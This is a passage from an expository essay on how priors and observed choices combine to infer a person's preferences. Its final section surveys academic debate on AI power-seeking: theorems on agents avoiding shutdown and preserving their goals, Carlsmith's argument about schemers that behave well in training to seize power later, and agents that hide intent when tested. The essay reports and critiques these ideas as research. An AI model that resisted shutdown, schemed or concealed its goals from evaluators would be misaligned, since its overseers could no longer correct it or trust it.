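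The results also depend on how the language model is asked. A rival method called AutoElicit asks the same model the question in 100 different wordings and combines the replies. Without profiles, it predicted 69% of the Swiss travellers' choices correctly, better than the 56% in the table, but only 27% of the beer choices, which is worse than chance. Asking the language model to predict a person's choices directly, from a profile and any earlier choices, was never significantly better than using it to set a prior, and was sometimes up to 18 points worse. Arcanjo and colleagues say the wider evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate individual people.

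All these results come from fairly small language models. The researchers tried seven open models on three of the collections and found little difference in accuracy, apart from one older model that gave implausibly large sums of money. Larger models might have learned more about people, but no model can infer much about Anna from a profile that contains little information about her.

### Average accuracy and accuracy about Anna

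As we saw with reference classes, a prediction can be right on average for a group and still be poor for its members. Its average accuracy also doesn't determine how much we can learn from Anna's own behaviour. Suppose a population prior correctly predicts 70% of choices between a train and a car by always predicting the train. If everyone takes the train on 70% of days, we learn nothing about Anna in particular from seeing her take the car once. But if 70% of people always take the train and the rest always take the car, we can predict all her choices after seeing one journey.

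A similar problem affects estimates of preferences. In the example with a population mean of 0.7, if we estimate someone's coefficient of risk aversion from the population mean alone, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 0.4. If we use only her choices, it is 0.6. The weighted average of the two estimates reduces it to 0.33, and no other way of combining them does better on average over the whole population.

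But it does not do better for everyone. For a person with a true coefficient of θ, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² × (θ − μ)² + w² × s².

The first term comes from pulling Anna's estimate towards the mean, and the second from the noise in her choices. With the numbers above, the combined estimate is better than one based on her choices alone if her true coefficient is within about 0.82 of the mean, which is true of 96% of people. For the other 4%, the population data make the estimate worse. If Anna's true coefficient is 1.9, three standard deviations above the mean, the combined estimate will average only 1.07, and its typical error will be 0.85 instead of 0.6.

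The observer can't avoid this by ignoring the population whenever someone is unusual, because he doesn't know that person's true coefficient. Some people whose choices suggest a value of 1.5 really are that cautious, but more are closer to the average and happened to make unusually cautious choices. The group's true coefficients average 0.95, which is why the formula gives that number. To treat Anna as an exception, he would need some other reason to think she is one.

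Anna's choices can sometimes provide that reason. Chajewska and Koller suggest using a population model to find people whose answers are very unlikely, then asking them more questions in case there was a mistake. An estimate of 1.5 is unremarkable, since estimates in this population have a standard deviation of 0.72. An estimate of 3.5 would be nearly four standard deviations above the mean. The formula would reduce it to 1.56, but a careful observer would first check whether Anna had understood the questions and whether she belonged to that population.

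## When does behaviour make the choice of prior irrelevant?

Population data matter less as we see more of Anna's own choices. Two observers who start with very different priors will come to agree about her if both give her true utility function some probability and her choices distinguish it from the alternatives. If her choices can't distinguish it, the observers may still disagree after watching her all her life.

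### Ten choices against three

Suppose one observer uses a survey to set prior odds of 2 to 1 that Anna's utility for money is clearly concave. Another uses a counting prior, which gives odds of 1 to 1,000. Anna then makes a series of independent choices, each with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of clearly concave utility.

| Choices seen | Survey observer | Counting observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
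| 3 | 54 to 1 | 27 to 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,458 to 1 | 729 to 1,000 |
| 9 | 39,366 to 1 | 19.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 118,098 to 1 | 59 to 1 |

The survey observer needs three choices to reach odds of 20 to 1, and the counting observer needs ten. Her odds are always 2,000 times his, but their probabilities converge. After ten choices she is 99.999% sure and he is 98.3% sure, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

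Because the odds grow exponentially, even extreme priors don't require very many choices. An observer who started at 1 to 1,000,000 would need 16. One who counted functions in one-dollar steps, and so gave concavity a probability of 1 in a number with 158 digits, would need 334. (That assumes each choice still had a Bayes factor of 3. Real choices wouldn't, because many of the functions he counted differ from concave ones only by tiny bumps.)

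Real choices are also less consistent. If people with clearly concave utility refuse a bet 90% of the time and others refuse it 30% of the time, an acceptance is seven times as likely from the others, so it cancels almost two refusals. If Anna's utility is clearly concave, the counting observer then typically needs about 13 choices instead of ten. If each choice has a Bayes factor of only 1.14, the most the Rotterdam experiment would allow, the two observers need about 18 and 77 choices. The weight on a population mean shrinks in a similar way as independent choices accumulate.

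The choices have to be independent. Suppose 90% of people with clearly concave utility refuse this bet every time, and 30% of everyone else also refuse it every time because they never trust coins. Anna's first refusal then has a Bayes factor of 3, but her next nine add no further evidence, and the counting observer's odds stay at 3 to 1,000. To learn more, he has to offer her different bets, preferably ones that don't use coins.

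### Priors that prevent agreement

No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, and a small enough prior probability has almost the same effect. Otherwise, the difference between the conclusions of Anna's observers soon stops mattering, although it never disappears completely. They therefore literally fit the claim, made by one participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Against Expected Utility*, that agents with different priors always reach different conclusions, even with the same evidence.

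The claim is more plausible for the participant's own example, someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. That number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. If each piece of evidence had a Bayes factor of 3, the number of pieces needed to overcome that prior would be a tower one three shorter.

Another participant answers that a good prior should summarise what we know but still be open to contradiction by the data. If the data clearly fit none of the possibilities a statistician allowed for, she should change the prior. This practice is called model checking.

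Without such checks, observers can agree on something false. If Anna's utility is linear but she is averse to losses, and neither observer allows for this, her repeated refusals will make both almost certain that her utility is clearly concave.

### Poirier's result

Statisticians call a feature of a model identified if enough data of the available kind would fix it uniquely. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) explains that an observer can still use Bayes' rule when some features are not identified, as long as his prior is a genuine probability distribution. But the data will be uninformative about some quantities, so his beliefs about them will not change.

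Suppose Anna's choices can show whether she is cautious with ordinary sums of money, but not whether her utility has a ceiling that only enormous sums would approach. Once we know how cautious she is, the ceiling makes no difference to the probability of any choice we see. Bayes' rule then gives

P(ceiling | cautious, choices) = P(ceiling | cautious).

The right-hand side comes entirely from the prior. An observer might think that 80% of cautious people and 40% of others have a ceiling, and that Anna has a 50% chance of being cautious. He then starts with a 60% probability that she has a ceiling. When her choices show that she is cautious, this probability rises to 80% and stays there. Someone who thinks only 20% of cautious people have a ceiling will end at 20% after seeing the same choices.

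The observer who went from 60% to 80% learned from Anna's choices only that she is cautious. The link between her caution and the ceiling came from his prior, though he may feel that he learned about the ceiling from her. Similarly, her choices may show that she counts losses double without changing his opinion about whether this is a preference or a mistake.

Poirier also considers improper priors, whose total probability is infinite instead of 1. An even spread over all possible ceilings above a million dollars is one example. Data often turn an improper prior into a proper distribution, but Poirier warns that this can fail when a feature isn't identified. An observer with this prior and no data about the ceiling would never get a usable probability for it.

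### When we know how a person chooses

Behaviour and simplicity may not be enough to separate a person's goals from her planner, and even if we knew the planner, some of her goals could remain hidden. This problem has been studied in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that when we know the planner p, we can distinguish two reward functions R₁ and R₂ if and only if p(R₁) ≠ p(R₂), meaning that the planner produces different behaviour for each.

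Even if a planner always finds the best course of action, a constant reward function fits any behaviour, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best, as with utility functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the same behaviour can be best under two reward functions that differ by more than scale. If Anna always takes the train instead of the bus, we learn that she prefers the train, but not by how much.

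As we saw, a planner that makes worse mistakes less often can reveal more about its reward function, but two reward functions can still be impossible to distinguish. Suppose Anna leaves home every morning and returns every night. One reward function gives her 5 points whenever she enters a certain café and takes away 5 whenever she leaves it, while another gives her nothing for either. Every round trip has the same total under both, so they predict the same behaviour if only totals matter. We would need to distinguish them only if she could end her day at the café, for instance by moving into the flat upstairs.

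Behaviour can also fail to distinguish two reward functions when their differences average out over chance outcomes. Suppose Anna's ferry is on time on half of all days. If we add 3 points to her reward for a punctual trip and subtract 3 from her reward for a late one, the ferry's average value stays the same, and so does her predicted behaviour. But if a new timetable made the ferry punctual 90% of the time, its average value would be 2.4 points higher under the altered function than under the original. We might then be able to tell which function is right from her choice between the ferry and the bus.

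*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows rewards to depend on what an action leads to, as in the ferry example, whereas some earlier work did not. It also cites Cao and colleagues' result that observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Gambles are useful for the same reason, since Anna's answers about every possible gamble would determine her utility function if she maximised expected utility.

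In practice, we know the planner only roughly. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so they study how large an error in the model we can tolerate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but improving the models reduced those errors. We can also be wrong about a person's options. If Anna takes the bus because she has never heard of the ferry, her choice isn't evidence that she dislikes boats.

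### A ceiling above a million dollars

Bounded utility shows how a feature can be unidentified even when we understand a person's everyday choices perfectly. Suppose Anna's utility for a total wealth of x dollars is one of these:

- Unbounded: √x for every x.
- Bounded: √x up to a million dollars, and 2,000 − 1,000,000/√x above that.

Both functions give a million dollars a utility of 1,000 and have the same slope there. Above a million, the unbounded function rises without limit, while the bounded one never reaches 2,000.

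Both functions assign the same utility to every sum up to a million dollars, so they give the same probability to every choice between gambles on such sums, and the Bayes factor is 1. However many of these choices an observer sees, their odds for the bounded function stay where they started, whether that was 2 to 1 or 1 to 1,000.

The functions differ sharply for larger sums. Suppose Anna can choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a billion and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected utility is about 3,160 under the unbounded function, so she should take it, but only about 197 under the bounded one, so she should refuse.

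Buying a lottery ticket does not show which of the two utility functions fits Anna, because she should not buy one under either. Suppose she has 250,000 dollars and can pay 2 dollars for a 1 in 300 million chance of 100 million. Paying for the ticket lowers her utility by 0.002 units, and the chance of winning adds only about 0.00003, even under the unbounded function. If she buys one anyway, she is probably paying for the excitement.

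We could ask her about the billion dollars. The choices we can observe don't identify the ceiling, but her answer to a hypothetical question would be some evidence about it. How strong that evidence is depends on whether people who have never had a million dollars can predict what they would do if offered a chance at a billion.

### Does insensitivity to numbers show that utility is bounded?

Some people argue that we already have evidence of a ceiling, because people barely respond to the number of lives at stake. In one survey, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively. *Scope Insensitivity*, another online essay, reports that when the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people a year, a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23.

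Taken at face value, these answers count against linear utility, but they don't show that there is a ceiling. At least three formulas fit both water figures exactly. In the first, payment is proportional to the risk raised to the power 0.22. In the second, each doubling of the risk adds the same amount. Both rise without limit, while the third has a ceiling just above $15.23. If the risk rose another hundredfold, to 243 deaths per 1,000, the payment would be about $41 under the first formula and about $23 under the second, and it would hardly increase under the third.

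The payments may also be weak evidence of how much people value lives. *Scope Insensitivity* mentions two other explanations. People may imagine a single typical victim and respond to that image, whatever the number. Or they may spend enough to feel they have done their duty, an amount that depends on their personality and finances, not on how many birds they save. People also can't pay more than they have. Each group in the bird survey saw a different number, so nobody said that 200,000 birds were worth about as much to them as 2,000.

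Critics of linear utility need not rely on such surveys. *Unbounded linear utility functions?* questions why anyone would adopt a linear, unbounded function, but it also accepts that people really are insensitive to numbers and suggests that most are poorly equipped to reason about the matter. If so, many of them might respond more strongly to numbers after reflection.

*Against Expected Utility* rejects the view that human utility is bounded. It describes someone whose utility for saving lives levels off so quickly that saving 2,000 is worth only 0.001% more than saving 1,000. She would not accept a 1% risk of losing 1,000 people for a 99% chance of saving 2,000, a trade the paper considers obviously good. A commenter replies that the example sets the bound far too low.

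Choices can rule out a low ceiling on a person's utility, because someone with that ceiling would refuse the trade. But someone with a ceiling near a trillion lives would accept it. No finite set of choices can rule out every ceiling or show that there is one, because we can extend any utility function that fits the choices either with a ceiling or without one. An observer's opinion about very high ceilings therefore has to come from his prior.

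### Letting a formula fill the gap

If we try to avoid this problem by fitting a standard formula to the choices we have seen, the formula will give definite predictions about kinds of choices that Anna has never made, and those predictions may be absurd.

Suppose Anna has 50,000 dollars and turns down a coin toss that would lose her 100 dollars or win her 110. If she maximises expected utility and has the same coefficient of relative risk aversion at every level of wealth, her refusal implies a coefficient of at least 45. If someone then gave her a coin toss that pays 50,000 dollars or nothing, a coefficient of 45 implies that she would sell it for about 800 dollars.

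A different formula would not necessarily help, because the absurd consequences of refusing Anna's bet at every level of wealth follow from Rabin's calibration theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. The theorem assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, and it also applies to smaller bets. If an expected-utility maximiser refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11 at every level of wealth, she will also refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning any amount, however large.

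We can check this with simple arithmetic. Let r be the value to Anna of the last 10 dollars she owns. Because she refuses the small bet, the next 11 dollars are worth at most r to her. The same refusal when she is 11 dollars richer means that the following 11 are worth no more than the 10 just before them, and by concavity those are worth at most 10/11 of r. Each further 11 dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as the previous 11. All the money she could ever win is therefore worth at most

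r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

A loss of 100 dollars can be split into ten blocks of 10, the first worth r. Because she refuses the bet when she is 10 dollars poorer, the second block is worth at least as much as the first. Each later block is worth at least as much as the one before it plus a tenth of the one before that. The ten blocks are therefore worth at least r, r, 1.1r, 1.2r, 1.31r and so on, which add up to about 14.2r. No prize is worth more than 11r to her, so none can make up for an equal chance of losing 100 dollars.

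An observer who accepts the assumptions can thus become certain about enormous bets after seeing only tiny ones. In the ceiling example, the data also didn't cover large sums, but the observer could see that he was relying on his prior, whereas here the assumptions hide the gap in the data.

### Replies to Rabin

Rabin shows that strange results follow even if someone refuses such bets only over a limited range of wealth. This answers the objection that nobody refuses them at every level of wealth, since a billionaire might accept them. Suppose someone refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars, and we know only that her utility isn't convex above that. If she has 340,000 dollars, she must also refuse to risk 4,000 dollars to win 635,670.

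There is also some evidence that people do refuse such bets over a wide range. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Cox and colleagues offered 41 German students a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of 100 euros less or 110 euros more. The sure sum took six values from 3,000 to 110,000 euros, and a majority chose it each time, though not necessarily the same students. The students had only a small chance of being paid.

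Another reply is that the theorem tests only one use of expected utility theory, in which outcomes are levels of total wealth. The theory also allows outcomes to be gains and losses, in which case refusing a bet today implies nothing about refusing it when richer. Cox and Sadiraj (2006) argue that the theorem therefore either has no general implication for expected utility or is a problem for every theory with a concave function of positive payoffs, including those with loss aversion. The German results fit the second possibility, because all the sums on offer were positive. Bleichrodt and colleagues answer that measuring outcomes from a person's present position abandons the classical theory, because it makes her preferences depend on a reference point.

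Abandoning expected utility doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends similar arguments to many rival theories. Prospect theory's probability weighting can avoid the problem in simple cases. Someone with linear utility will refuse a 50-50 bet to win 11 dollars or lose 10 if they give the chance of winning a weight below 10/21, or about 48%. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this by raising each student's chance of winning enough to cancel the effect of the weighting, to 63% on average, and 74% still refused.

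A deeper explanation may be that people consider small bets in isolation. Anna's wealth is already uncertain because of her job, her health and the price of her house. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that for any favourable bet with limited stakes, some level of background risk makes accepting clearly better, in that she is at least as likely to end up above any given level of wealth as she would be if she declined. It argues that plausible levels of background risk are enough when the bet is small. Someone who wanted more money and took these other risks into account would then accept. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that people may ignore background risk because the outcomes of the bet they are offered come to mind more easily.

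### From small bets to large ones

If Anna judges small bets in isolation, her refusals may not tell us how she would make a decision large enough for her to think about all her finances. Even theories that agree about small bets make very different predictions about large ones. Suppose we ask how much she would need to win before she would risk 1,000 dollars on a coin toss:

- If she maximises expected utility and refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110 at every level of wealth, no prize is large enough.
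- If her utility is linear but she counts losses double, she accepts any prize above 2,000 dollars.
- In a model from *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the effect of loss aversion weakens as the stakes rise. Someone can refuse to lose 10 dollars or win 11, yet accept a larger bet with the same proportions. If 1,000 dollars is a large enough stake, a prize of 1,100 could be sufficient.

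Repeating the small bet can't tell us which of these theories is right about Anna, because all three predict that she will refuse. To predict her response to larger risks, an observer should offer her larger bets, or study people who have faced them. He could ask, for example, whether she would risk 1,000 dollars to win 5,000. If the probability that she accepts is 10% under the expected-utility explanation, allowing for mistakes, and 90% under constant loss aversion, a single acceptance multiplies the odds of loss aversion relative to expected utility by 9.

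That answer would not separate constant loss aversion from loss aversion that weakens with the stakes, since both predict that Anna will accept. Her answer to a bet of 1,000 dollars against 1,500 might separate them. He would not learn much from either answer about whether she would bet her house, and would do better to find out how she insures it.

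## What do results about most utility functions say about an agent whose psychology is unknown?

We know a good deal about what people want before we meet any particular person, but we might not know as much about a mind with an unfamiliar design. Most of the debate about how to reason without such knowledge concerns artificial agents, and much of it responds to two claims the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2012. One is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If both are true, we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants.

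### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Its agents move between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state.

Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle in the kitchen or the garage. It chooses the outcome with the highest long-run average reward, and the three outcomes are worth 5, 3 and 1 a day in some order.

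| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Shut down |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Stay on |

Staying on is better in four of the six cases. This holds for any three different numbers, because the result depends only on which outcome has the largest.

The proof of the general theorem exchanges the rewards for "off" and "kitchen", which turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Different functions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour shutdown. The same argument works whenever the set of outcomes one action leads to contains a copy of another action's set, with some conditions on how the sets overlap.

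This guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three quarters for a small example. They suggest perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues connect these results to power, which they define roughly as the best reward an agent could obtain, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is an independent random number between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for a robot that is off and 2/3 for one that can choose between two rooms.

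The theorem applies to any distribution over reward functions, not just an even one. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that "off" has the highest reward, and gives the kitchen and the garage 5% each. In two of the three ways to arrange these probabilities among the outcomes, staying on is more likely to be best than shutting down. His own distribution is the third, so he can accept the theorem and still expect the robot to shut down. Only an observer who thinks every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely has to conclude that staying on is best with a probability of 2/3. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

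Turner and colleagues also don't claim to have shown what any trained system will do. Their theorem is about optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. It also doesn't model how training produces goals. They point out that we have prior information about this, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Keeping options open also need not harm anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

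### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) investigates what would follow if an agent's desires were drawn at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

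If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. A robot that could choose only between "off" and "kitchen" would therefore choose each with probability 1/2. The 2/3 in the earlier example comes entirely from the later choice between rooms.

Gallow does find three biases, which we can illustrate by drawing all the numbers from the same bell curve:

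- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility varies less across possible desires if the act could lead to several outcomes, because high and low numbers partly cancel out. Suppose two acts have certain results, and a third is a coin toss between two further results. She chooses the coin toss with a probability of about 30% and each of the others with a probability of about 35%.
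- She favours acts that lead to more choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best of the ten, so she waits with a probability of 90%.
- She often favours keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She is comparing one outcome with the better of two others, so she keeps her desires with a probability of 2/3.

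*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not neglecting the means to a goal it has. Gallow assumes in the calculation that Sia judges a change in her desires by the desires she has when she chooses, so the disagreement is about what rationality requires, not about the effect of drawing desires at random.

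None of the biases leads directly to the behaviour that worries Bostrom. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices, even though each round has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

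### Which positions are more powerful?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for results that need weaker assumptions, and doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that rearranging a utility function's values among outcomes doesn't change its probability, and that no region of possible utility functions has a probability of zero.

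Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent whose psychology is unknown is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. With some idealisation, this supports the claim that agents tend to favour survival, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

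But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. To see the difficulty, suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions:

- In position A, it can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

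An agent that is easy to please might think one outcome terrible and the other three equally good. It prefers A, where it can be certain of avoiding the terrible outcome. An agent that is hard to please might think one outcome good and the other three equally bad. It prefers B, where it can get the good outcome half the time instead of a third. Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. He proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent is more likely to choose.

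The results are more informative when an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the agent's prospects were already very good. Tarsney thinks we could learn much less from the results about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is often risky. He also says he has given no reason to think the goals of actual artificial agents are anything close to random.

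### Wanting power and taking it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports predictions of catastrophe. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity, we would have to show that they would pursue power almost no matter how much it harmed us, not just that power would be useful to them.

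Thorstad also objects to the way the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose we replace the robot's single "off" state with Dreamland, which it can never leave but where it can move between many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland contains ten of the twelve outcomes, it contains the best one in 10 out of 12 arrangements. By the original reasoning, we should now expect the robot to enter Dreamland.

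A defender of that reasoning could accept this, but then the danger seems easy to avoid, since designers could offer every agent a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much the same and value them similarly. That is more plausible, but the defender would have to give up the assumption that every arrangement of rewards is equally likely. The observer would then be relying on a claim about the agent's psychology, namely how its goals treat similar outcomes.

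### Counting the goals of trained systems

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, makes another argument in his report *Scheming AIs*, based on counting the goals that training might produce. A schemer is a system that behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other goals later. Carlsmith argues that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well would help it pursue that goal later. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high rewards, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

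Carlsmith is more convinced by a weaker version that he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, at least if scheming is a good strategy for achieving long-term goals. So without some further reason to think training wouldn't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

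Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that both versions rely on the principle of indifference, and that the same reasoning would have led us to expect that neural networks can't learn. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. Networks usually learn patterns that also work on new problems, although counting would lead us to expect them to almost always overfit like this.

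Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got almost everything right on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these bad networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Training therefore does not resemble a random choice among all the functions that fit the data.

In the comments below the essay, several commenters defend counting combinations of a network's parameters instead of counting functions. Parameters are the internal settings that a network's behaviour depends on, and more combinations of them produce simple functions than complicated ones. If we count these combinations, we should expect networks to generalise, so the example about addition no longer refutes counting. One commenter adds that any reasonable measure would still give most of the weight to goals that differ from human values.

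Another commenter asks what we can learn from counting possibilities when some have much more weight than others. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The commenter also mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although a vast number of strange rules would still have fitted those levels.

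A defender of counting arguments replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A system that understood it was in training could behave perfectly whatever its goals were, so more training examples would not rule out bad goals in the same way. The defender also accepts that if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

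If a schemer and an honest system would behave identically in training, the observer's odds depend entirely on how likely he thought training was to produce each of them, as with the ceiling on Anna's utility. Success on new addition problems shows that we can't get the odds just by counting functions. It doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, because a schemer would get those problems right too.

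Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. To support this estimate, they need further claims about what training favours. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They give this argument only briefly, and it seems too weak to support such a low figure on its own.

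They also deny that a trained network has a separate goal that we could draw from a list. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and a goal is just our summary of them. For example, natural selection favored frogs that caught enough flies, whether they aimed at flies or at small black dots. But we might still want to know what a frog would do if shown a black bead. Even an observer who doesn't talk about goals needs a prior over what a system will do in situations its training didn't cover.

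### Would the same reasoning have failed for people?

Critics can point out that counting utility functions would have led to badly wrong predictions about people's preferences, as we saw with Anna's ranking of pleasant and painful events.

Thorstad notes that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. We can assign his four different values to these outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. His upbringing and capacity to learn made those 18 very unlikely, so he was not lucky to avoid them. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad arrangements without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an artificial agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data.

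Defenders of a wide prior can reply that we know this about people because we have observed so many of them. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny circle. If an artificial agent could be anywhere on the map, what we know about people may not apply to it.

Defenders can also draw a different lesson from human history. Natural selection rewarded having descendants, but people came to want other things for their own sake. Someone who knew only what the process rewarded could easily have got our goals wrong. So even if we know exactly what developers reward, we may not know what the resulting system wants.

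Not knowing an agent's psychology is a good reason to take several possibilities seriously, but not to spread probability evenly over all goals. An even spread can make an observer almost certain of something false. Considering different hypotheses about how the agent's goals form is a better way to express uncertainty.

For example, suppose developers train the robot to prefer shutdown whenever they ask for it. Let s be the probability that this works. If it fails, suppose every arrangement of the rewards for "off", "kitchen" and "garage" is equally likely. The probability that staying on is best for the robot is then

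(1 − s) × 2/3.

Someone who thinks the training has a 95% chance of working gets about 3%, and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance gets about 33%. If the robot could choose among a million rooms instead of two, the figures would rise only to about 5% and 50%. The disagreement about training therefore affects the result much more than the number of outcomes does.

Training failures need not resemble random draws either. The agent in the coin game ended up going right, which was close to what its developers wanted. Thorstad mentions another agent that learned to collect keys and open chests with them, then ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Both mistakes came from patterns in the training environments, and someone who knew those environments well might have predicted them.

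The two sides disagree mainly about how much we know about this process. Thorstad thinks modern language models understand instructions and morality too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do because, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower us would have good reason not to say so.

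In a discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that critics should object to how he spreads probability over Sia's desires, and he asks them which distribution he should use instead. If Sia were human, we could start with a survey of people's desires. For artificial agents, the closest equivalent would be to train many of them in similar ways and record what they do in situations their training didn't cover, as Langosco and colleagues did on a small scale. The results might still be a poor guide to much more capable agents, especially ones that could tell when they were being tested.
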